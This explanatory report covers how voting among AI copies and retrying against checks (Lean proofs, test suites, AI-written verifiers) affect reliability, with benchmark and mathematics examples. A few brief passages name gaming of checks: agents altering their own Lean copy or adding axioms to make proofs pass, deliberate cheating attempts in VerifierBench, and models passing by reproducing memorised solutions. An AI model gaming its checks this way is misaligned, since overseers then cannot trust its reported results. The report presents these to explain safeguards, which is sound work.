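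At each move, the first copy answered at temperature zero and the others at 0.1, with a limit of 750 tokens per answer. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most votes ended after three answers. After that, the number of undecided votes shrank exponentially with each further round, as the theory predicts.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on one peg the list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of that peg. Some copies read the list backwards, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto the peg. These copies disagreed about where disk 13 belonged in the list, which split their votes between two wrong answers and can only have helped the right one. The researchers drew more answers afterwards, and the right answer's lead kept growing.

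Before the full run, the researchers tested whether copies tend to fail at the same moves. Two independent runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves had no errors in common, but this test could have missed rare shared errors. If one move in 5,000 made every copy fail, a sample of 10,000 would miss all such moves about 14% of the time, and the full puzzle would contain about 200 of them. The full run is much better evidence, because it would probably have failed if most copies had given the same wrong answer at any move.

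Some copies made the same errors in the full run. If every move were equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong at one or two moves at most. The number was much higher when the software accepted answers of up to 2,048 tokens and repaired faulty formatting. Rejecting badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors. The error rate rose from roughly one in 1,000 for short answers to about one in ten for answers over 700 tokens. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average accuracy. The main benefit of red-flagging was that fewer copies made the same mistake.

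In one discarded answer, a copy overlooked that disk 2 was under disk 1 and could not move. It found three legal moves when there should have been only one under the strategy, and went over the same possibilities until it reached the token limit.

### What the puzzle made easy

MAKER shows that voting can remove almost all random error from a very long task. But the Towers of Hanoi has several features that made this easier. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the copies only had to apply it. They moved the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and in between made the only legal move that left it where it was. The task had also been divided into steps in advance, every step had exactly one right answer under the strategy, and a program could compare the answers character by character. The researchers could also compute the right answers beforehand, and they used these to measure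 the error rate and choose *k*.

A few lines of ordinary code solve the puzzle perfectly and almost for free. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to study how reliably models carry out long instructions. They distinguish execution, which MAKER tests, from insight, meaning the ideas and plans a task may require. It is fair to test execution alone, but the employees in Karnofsky's argument spend much of their time deciding what the steps should be.

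In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the copies did some of the splitting themselves. Given two large numbers to multiply, some copies suggested ways to split the problem into simpler ones, others voted on the suggestions, and the system repeated this on the parts. With enough votes, it got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of the six-digit ones. Here too, each problem had an exact answer, which a calculator could have found.

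### When most copies get one step wrong

The formulas assume that *p* is the same at every step and above one half. Suppose a task has one step at which copies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins that step only 23% of the time. If it needs a lead of ten, the right answer wins less than 2% of the time. The whole task cannot succeed more often than that step does, however well the copies do on the others. Average accuracy over a million steps would not reveal the problem, because one bad step hardly changes it.

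As with votes on whole answers, extra votes do not help at steps where most copies are wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this limit in general form. In a long task, such steps bring back the exponential decline in the chance of success that voting was meant to prevent. If one step in 100,000 is like this, a task of a million steps will almost certainly include several, and no value of *k* will prevent it from failing.

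*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with far fewer moves than the Towers of Hanoi. In it, *n* red and *n* blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them, and must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With 11 pieces a side (143 moves), OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs when a separate copy made each move. Voting with a lead of three raised this to 76%. With 12 pieces a side (168 moves), voting succeeded in only 16% of runs.

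Most moves had an error rate near zero, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few. The copies usually chose the right move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly. They tended to leave out one piece from a long row of identical pieces, whereas the disks in the Towers of Hanoi have different numbers. This test did not include red-flagging, which might not have caught a short, well-formatted answer with one piece missing.

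Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so mixing models could help. Pushkin and Abbé tried another approach. When copies disagree about a move, their system has new copies play out the next eight moves, starting from the current position or the one before it, and takes a vote among the moves they choose at the disputed step. A copy that reaches a difficult position in the middle of a sequence often handles it better than one that starts there. With this method, o4-mini solved 56% of the puzzles with 12 pieces a side and 76% of those with 13, using four to five times as much text as plain voting.

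The method identifies difficult moves by disagreement among the copies, but copies sometimes agree on a wrong answer. On the largest puzzles, copies of GPT-5.2 did this so often that the researchers could not rely on agreement among 17 copies and switched to samples of 70.

### From puzzles to ordinary work

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes the same combination of small steps and voting for business software. It assumes that copies err independently because each call uses a different random seed, but changing the seed does not change which answer is most common. The paper recommends splitting any step where copies are usually wrong, or giving it to a stronger model. An operator would first have to know which steps those are, and outside a puzzle the right answers are seldom known in advance.

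Ordinary work also has steps that depend on one another. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) is a pilot study of how to divide a real business task, working out the value-added tax on a transaction, into five subtasks that must all be right. If each were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, 77% of cases would be fully correct. According to the study, errors in such systems are rarely independent, because an agent that puts a product in the wrong category may then choose the wrong rate and exemptions too. When several mistakes fall on the same case, more than 77% of cases can be fully correct. But voting on the later steps cannot correct a case with the wrong category, because every voter starts from that category.

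Checks on intermediate results have a similar limit. Liu and colleagues analyse a system that retries each step until an attempt passes a check, and gives up after a fixed number of failures. More retries make the system less likely to get stuck, but they don't make the accepted steps more accurate. If later steps cannot repair a mistake, guaranteeing 95% success over 100 steps requires that no more than about one accepted step in 2,000 be wrong, or about one in 20,000 for 1,000 steps.

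### Networks of checks

In all these systems, work passes along a chain. Copies can also check overlapping parts of a task and share what they find. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts density evolution, a method engineers use to analyse error-correcting codes, to work out when such a network succeeds.

One method treats a task as a large set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each step of a proof is valid. Some copies judge single steps and may abstain, while others check several steps together. If a check of steps 1 to 3 passes, all three are valid. If it fails and other copies have already confirmed steps 1 and 2, the mistake must be in step 3. But if only step 1 has been confirmed, the failed check shows only that step 2 or step 3 is wrong. A passed check therefore usually settles more questions than a failed one, and each settled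 question can help settle others in the next round.

Density evolution tracks the share of questions that remain undecided after each round. A small change in the quality of the copies can change this share sharply. In a standard example from coding theory, each question belongs to three checks, and each check covers six questions and shows whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. If the copies abstain on fewer than about 43% of the questions and all the checks work, repeated rounds settle almost every question. Just above that threshold, a large share stays undecided however many rounds follow. Simulations agreed with the theory for networks in which the checks overlapped little. When several checks shared the same few questions, up to 4.7 times as many questions stayed undecided as the theory predicted.

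Unlike voting, this can use checks on related questions to settle a question that the copies assigned to it can't answer. However, the theory assumes that copies and checks may fail to answer but never answer wrongly. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik say that MAKER resembles their networks only in structure, and they leave confident mistakes and shared failures to later work.

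## Retrying until a reliable check passes

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, but a system with a verifier needs the right answer to turn up just once. Running many copies therefore helps most when the check never accepts a wrong attempt. Mathematics comes closest to this with proof assistants such as Lean. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, rejecting any wrong step however convincing it sounds.

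### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A system that stops at its first success always makes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − *p*, that attempt fails and the system must start again. The expected number of attempts *E* therefore satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

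| Success rate *p* | Average attempts until success | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If each attempt has a small probability *p* of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/*p* attempts. A copy that fails 99 times in 100 can therefore become 95% reliable with about 300 tries. If all 300 fail the check, the system returns nothing, so the user knows the task still needs doing.

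The gain is larger when a program can check parts of the work. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas (intermediate results) and a copy proves each one 10% of the time. A copy attempting the whole proof at once succeeds once in ten billion tries. But if Lean checks each lemma, the system can retry each one until it passes, which takes about 100 attempts in total. Somebody still has to choose ten lemmas that are true and that together prove the theorem.

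### Why coverage rises slowly on a benchmark

The formula holds for one task. On a benchmark with tasks of varying difficulty, coverage rises more slowly than the average *p* would suggest, because repeated attempts soon solve the easy tasks and then have only the hard ones left to work on. Here are two imaginary benchmarks with the same average success rate of 10%:

| Attempts per task | Every task has *p* = 10% | A third each with *p* = 29%, 1% and 0 |
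|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 54% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 67% |

Coverage on the second benchmark can never pass 67%, because no number of attempts solves a task with *p* = 0.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with models that are now long out of date. On 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, with the answer key as a perfect check, the coverage of Llama-3-8B rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. The researchers also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the key: a vote, an AI scorer, and a vote weighted by the scores. Over the same range, the most that any of these methods improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

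Repeated attempts did not solve every task. The Pythia models, a family of small models trained on little code, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts on only one GSM8K problem, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage *c* often follows

ln *c* ≈ *a* *k*ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to the data. Once coverage is high, −ln *c* is close to the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If *b* is −0.3, for example, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

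This seems odd at first, because the chance of failing every attempt at any single task shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the number of very hard tasks. After *k* attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*. The share of tasks below that line shrinks as *k* grows, at a rate that depends on how many tasks have a *p* close to zero. For instance, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share unsolved after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law only if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 does too.

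One exception in their data supports this explanation. In tests of repeated attempts to trick models into complying with harmful requests, the attacks' failure rate followed a power law for most models but fell faster for Llama-3-8B. Every request eventually worked on that model, so there was no tail of nearly impossible tasks to slow the decline.

Newer models show the same slowing. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very difficult mathematics problems. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. If every problem had been equally hard, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5.

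Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each one 100 more times. It failed every time. If *p* had been even 1% on all ten, the chance of 1,000 failures would have been about one in 23,000. But the problems could still be very hard rather than impossible. A problem that takes ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has a *p* of about one in a thousand, so it would take about 700 attempts to have an even chance of solving it.

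Changing the system sometimes solved problems that repeated attempts had not. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's records had solved, probably because it was the only one that could search the web.

### Retries that use the error messages

The formula also assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. But Lean reports where a proof fails and what remains to be proved, so an agent can repair its work instead of starting again. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback in a simple loop. The model edits a proof, sees Lean's response after every edit, and submits the proof when it seems complete. If the checker rejects it, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues from there. One successful attempt went through 1,123 such rounds, and another kept working for 95 hours.

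With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, in a single run each. It solved the other two after a few more attempts. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solved 93 of the same 672 problems by restarting a much smaller model from scratch. Most of that difference may come from the models rather than the feedback.

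Moalla and colleagues give a fairer comparison by running the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five research problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, while matching that rate with groups of three shorter attempts cost $202. Repeated attempts reached higher success rates on larger budgets, so neither approach is always better. On six Erdős problems, including these five, one attempt with detailed prompts beat six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts included an instruction not to give up just because a problem was open.

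All sixteen attempts at the sixth problem, number 125, failed. Sixteen failures alone would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 17% per attempt. But every attempt ended with Lean running out of time, which suggests a systematic obstacle. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system from Google DeepMind that used the same language model, solved the problem.

Even with feedback, each further gain costs much more than the last. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and accepted only proofs or disproofs that passed a Lean-based checker. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them with up to $50 to spend on each. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random sample of 100 with the limit raised to $200. The share settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Most of these conjectures had probably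 received little attention from mathematicians, so the percentages would be lower for famous problems.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to formalise the proof in Lean and verify it.

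The formula for independent retries does not describe this run, because the agents exchanged results as they worked. Having many agents let OpenAI try many approaches at once. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, and encouraged them to try different methods. It then used its coding agent, Codex, to gather the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that solved the problem had received such prompts. Groups could therefore build on useful ideas that only one of them had found.

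OpenAI's researchers directed much of the work. They had first put agents on every open Millennium problem and on some easier ones. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to work from. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. OpenAI reports no comparison run with fewer agents or with the earlier version alone, so it is hard to tell how much the 10,000 copies contributed.

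The proof also built on years of human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into a flow that breaks down. Their version needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the remaining task was to make that force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, suggests that OpenAI may have benefited from drafts the two had entered into its tools. OpenAI denies this, though Willison (2026) quotes its admission that de-identified usage data could have helped to improve its models.

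The 17 hours of formalisation may matter more for the argument about numbers than the 88 hours of searching. In 2005 two experts estimated that a person needed a working week to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Cook (2026) assumes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that a page of research takes 20 times as long, and calculates that OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. The comparison is loose because it compares hours of human labour with elapsed hours for an AI system. Even so, researchers can now use a proof checker on results that would once have taken far too long to formalise.

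### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

Some answers are concrete enough to check with a short calculation. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture held that the whole map could then be reversed too, so it would never send two points to the same place.

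In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited the AI model Claude Fable with the work that led to it and Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

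(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm where the three points go by substituting the numbers. Ramos and colleagues verified both this and the determinant in Isabelle, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement.

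Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, all of which have to cancel. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A perfect check would not help a million copies guessing at random, because their *p* would be practically zero. The model has to produce good candidates often enough for repeated attempts to find one.

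### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Moalla and colleagues found several incorrectly formalised statements while running their system on a public collection of formalised conjectures. The formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, lacked a hypothesis, and the system produced a short, valid disproof of that version. The mistake was easy to recognise because the real conjecture was proved two decades ago, but a missing hypothesis in an obscure conjecture might go unnoticed.

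Retrying makes this problem worse, because faulty statements tend to be easier to settle than correct ones. Suppose that 2% of the statements in a collection are faulty, and a system settles all of the faulty ones but only 10% of the correct ones. About one in six of its accepted results would then concern a faulty statement. The share can be much lower in practice. Human reviewers found no faulty statements among the 44 sequence conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had settled. Conjectures about whole numbers are relatively unlikely to be faulty, because they rely on few complicated definitions.

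A faulty statement can also be impossible to prove, and then retrying wastes effort. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that passed several rounds of AI review while researchers were formalising a branch of statistics. The agent kept leaving gaps in its proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before proof attempts begin, and check it again if the attempts keep failing.

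Sometimes the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that members of an online forum judged an AI solution to be only partial because the problem was vaguely worded. Further work with GPT-5.2 Pro and a proving system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof that they accepted as a full solution. Although Lean could check each proof, people had to agree on what the problem meant.

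The checking system also needs protection from the agents that use it. An agent with access to its own copy of Lean could alter the software, add a convenient axiom, or change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski therefore compiled each proof in a separate, clean environment. A program called SafeVerify then compared the result with a trusted copy of the statement and rejected any proof that added axioms. Adamczewski also rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's results with a second program. This program rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources, which lowered the total from 147 to 144.

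Formal proof also has uses outside mathematics. Cook suggests using it to show that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) limits its owner's liability. A reader commented on the post that such a proof shows only that people have built what they wrote down, and that deciding what to write down is the expensive human work.

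## Retrying against a check that makes mistakes

Most work has no checker as reliable as Lean. Programmers use test suites, which run a program on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite can pass a program that fails on an untested input (a false acceptance) or fail a correct program because a test is badly written (a false rejection). Retries make up for random false rejections, because another correct attempt will eventually pass, but they cannot make up for false acceptances, because the system stops at the first attempt that passes, even if it is wrong.

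### The accuracy of accepted answers

How often an accepted answer is right depends on three numbers: the chance *p* that an attempt is correct, the rate *t* at which the check accepts correct attempts, and the rate *f* at which it accepts wrong ones. An attempt is correct and passes with probability *pt*, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

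*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. Out of 100 attempts, 20 are correct and 18 of those pass. The other 80 are wrong and 8 of those pass. So 18 of the 26 accepted answers, or about 69%, are correct.

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. It affects only the chance that something passes, which is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ after *n* attempts, where *s* is the chance that a single attempt passes (here 26%). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a correct answer is the product of the two:

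| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | Accuracy of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% | 69% |
| 5 | 54% | 24% | 22% | 69% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% | 69% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 0.2% | 69% |

With twenty attempts, the system almost always returns something, but it returns a wrong answer nearly four times as often as with one. Unlike a user who gets nothing, one who gets a wrong answer that passed the check may not know the task still needs doing.

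The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are *p*/(1 − *p*) times *t*/*f*. In the example, the odds are 1 to 4 before the check, and the check multiplies them by 9, which gives 9 to 4. The same check gives 90% accuracy if *p* is 50%, but only 32% if *p* is 5% and 8% if *p* is 1%. If the check were perfect, a copy that succeeds 1% of the time could become 95% reliable with about 300 tries.

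A check that rarely accepts wrong answers is almost as good as a perfect one over a few attempts. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the chance of returning a correct answer by at most *n* times *f*, where *n* is the number of attempts and *f* is the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. If *f* is one in a thousand, ten attempts lower that chance by at most one percentage point, but a thousand attempts could lower it a great deal. Methods that need many copies therefore need a more accurate check.

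### Adding more checks

Suppose an attempt must also pass a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks make mistakes independently, 81% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones pass both. Out of 1,000 attempts, 162 correct ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so the accuracy rises to about 95%.

However, wrong answers often pass both checks for the same reason. For example, two test suites may both omit the input on which a program fails. Suppose half of the false acceptances come from wrong answers that always pass. Then 40 of the 800 wrong attempts pass any number of checks. The other 760 pass each check about 5% of the time, so only about two of them pass both. The two checks therefore accept 162 correct and 42 wrong attempts, so only about 79% of the accepted attempts are correct.

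A third check of this kind would lower the accuracy slightly, to 78%, because it would reject a tenth of the remaining correct attempts and almost none of the remaining wrong ones. With ten such checks, the accuracy would be 64%, lower than with one.

Accepting answers that pass most checks avoids accumulating false rejections, but it can also make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose that every correct answer convinces 90% of AI judges, one wrong answer in six convinces 60% of them, and the other wrong answers convince none. A single judge then has the same error rates as in the original example, and 69% of the answers it accepts are correct. A majority vote of a very large panel accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in six, so only 60% of the accepted answers are correct. Iyengar shows that, in general, majority voting lowers the accuracy of accepted answers exactly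 when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real AI judges met this condition on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six judges out of eight, but not on the science questions of GPQA.

### Answers that pass only after many attempts

For a single task, an answer that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Across many tasks, answers that pass later are less likely to be right, because later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where *p* is low and a larger share of passing answers is wrong.

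If a check accepts 0.5% of wrong attempts and only 1% of all attempts pass, about half of the passing attempts are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relation and tests it on mathematical problems. Human experts re-examined answers that an automatic check had accepted and found a larger share of wrong answers among those that had taken more attempts to get a pass. AI judges underestimated how many were wrong.

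Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, measured false acceptances in programming. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with small test suites. Other researchers had later written much more thorough tests for both. The original tests served as the check, and a program that passed them but failed the more thorough tests counted as a false acceptance. They collected at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model.

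One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded them down to whole numbers, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

False acceptances made up a larger share of passing programs for weaker models. For many of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so retries could not have brought them up to GPT-4o's accuracy even with unlimited computing power. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

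Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong answers do harm, even when computation is free. They illustrated the problem with figures for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It solves easy tasks, 58% of the total, 87% of the time, and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results, as shares of all tasks:

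| Attempt | Passes and is correct | Passes and is wrong | Accuracy of answers accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after the second attempt. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after the first, and if it does ten times as much, nobody should use the system at all.

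In the actual data, when the penalty for an error was four times the value of a correct answer, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison. The best limit was often below ten, but for the Code Llama and Command families, false acceptances increased slowly with the number of attempts, so many more retries were worthwhile when the penalty for errors was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these families differed from the others.

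These figures are mostly of historical interest, because the models are obsolete and HumanEval is easy for current ones. The accuracy limit still applies to any check that accepts some wrong answers, but the limit depends on the model and the tests. Iyengar later found that a stronger model's *wrong* attempts pass the tests more often than a weaker model's, both on these two sets of tasks and on a collection of programming-contest problems. This is compatible with the earlier result because the stronger model makes fewer wrong attempts. For example, if a weak model has *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1 and a strong one has *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, with *t* = 0.9 for both, then 69% of the weak model's accepted answers are correct, compared with 92% of the strong model's.

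Iyengar also replaced fixed limits with a plan based on a small pilot, in which a person labels a sample of attempts as right or wrong. A program uses these labels to estimate the success and error rates, then chooses how many attempts and checks to run. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The pilot still requires someone who can recognise a correct answer.

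### Right answers from wrong derivations

Whether an acceptance is false also depends on what the user wanted. Automatic graders in mathematics usually compare only the final answer with an answer key. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions step by step and found that many with right answers had faulty reasoning (*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*).

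One problem required finding the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The sum is about 3.85. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, calculated 3.32 but still gave the correct answer, 3. On a competition problem, Llama-3.1-70B wrote out seven steps, including "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes", then stated the right answer without doing any of the calculations.

Such solutions were more common on harder problems, and general-purpose models produced more of them than models trained for mathematics. Human-checked accuracy stayed below automatically graded accuracy as the number of attempts grew. The gap was largest for coverage, because it counts a problem as solved if even one attempt reaches the right number. Wang and colleagues found that much of coverage's apparent advantage over the answers a system selected disappeared when people checked the reasoning.

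A faulty derivation doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number, but it is a wrong answer for someone who needs a proof or a method to apply to other cases. The study did not include models trained to reason at length, so the problem may be more or less common in newer models.

### Tests that reject correct work

False rejections also make accepted answers less accurate, though less obviously. If a check rejects half of the correct attempts at random, the system needs about twice as many attempts to find one that is both correct and accepted, and wrong attempts can still pass in the meantime. In the first example, lowering *t* from 90% to 45% reduces the accuracy of accepted answers from 69% to 53%.

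Systematic false rejections are worse. When a check rejects every correct attempt at a task, more retries produce either nothing or a wrong answer.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, had tests of this kind. A model is given a problem's description and changes the project's code, which is then checked with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, although three experts had reviewed every problem before the set was published.

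The tests for 35.5% of the audited problems required specific implementation details. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. The tests for another 18.8% checked for extra features missing from the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.

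The 138 problems were difficult for the model, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set. But the flawed problems among them still make up about 16% of the 500. A score on this benchmark can therefore understate an agent's reliability. If the tests reject the natural solution, retrying cannot correct the score, though it may find an attempt that happens to match the tests. A model can also pass by reproducing the published solution from its training data, and OpenAI found evidence that several leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

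OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so incomplete that unfinished work passes. The same test suite can have both faults.

### When AI writes the checks

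Human-written tests exist for only a small part of the work that AI copies might do. The copies can also write tests, but Stroebl and colleagues left open how this would change their results. More recent work suggests that AI-written tests more often fail by rejecting correct work.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks, such as serving a bank customer or fixing a fault in software. Each model saw what an agent doing the task would see. The researchers then ran the checks on 4,993 hidden attempts, including several valid solutions to most tasks, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to cheat. Every model's checks were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21 to 70% of the valid attempts and rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid ones.

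Most of the false rejections came from checks that rejected everything. In a closer study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about a third of its checks were of this kind, and they produced more than 93% of the false rejections. A system that retries against such a check will never return an answer. These checks also make the high average rate of rejecting invalid work misleading, because they reject every invalid attempt without distinguishing it from a valid one.

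In one banking task, the agent had to submit a card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted operations, but left out a harmless query that the rules allowed. The check rejected all nine valid attempts because each included that query. GPT-6 Astra had tested the check on its own attempt, which did not use the query, but that test never passed either. In other cases, the model's tests passed only because its trial solutions shared the check's mistaken assumption. More reasoning effort hardly changed the overall scores.

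Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar pattern with smaller open models. They collected 2,464 programs for HumanEval tasks, 1,560 of which passed the extended tests. Test suites written by the Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct programs, although they rejected at least 94% of the wrong ones. The same models did much better when they judged whether a given program was correct.

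The models usually chose sensible inputs to test but worked out the expected outputs incorrectly. In a separate run with one of the Qwen models, 70% of the test suites ran without crashing but rejected the reference solution because an expected output was wrong.

Chen and colleagues also asked models to list all the acceptable answers to a question, for instance every word with a double letter from a short list. The models often left some out. Such omissions are hard to notice because a reviewer has to think of the missing answer. AI reviewers detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. Longer reasoning almost eliminated the omissions when a simple rule applied, but did not reliably fix the test suites.

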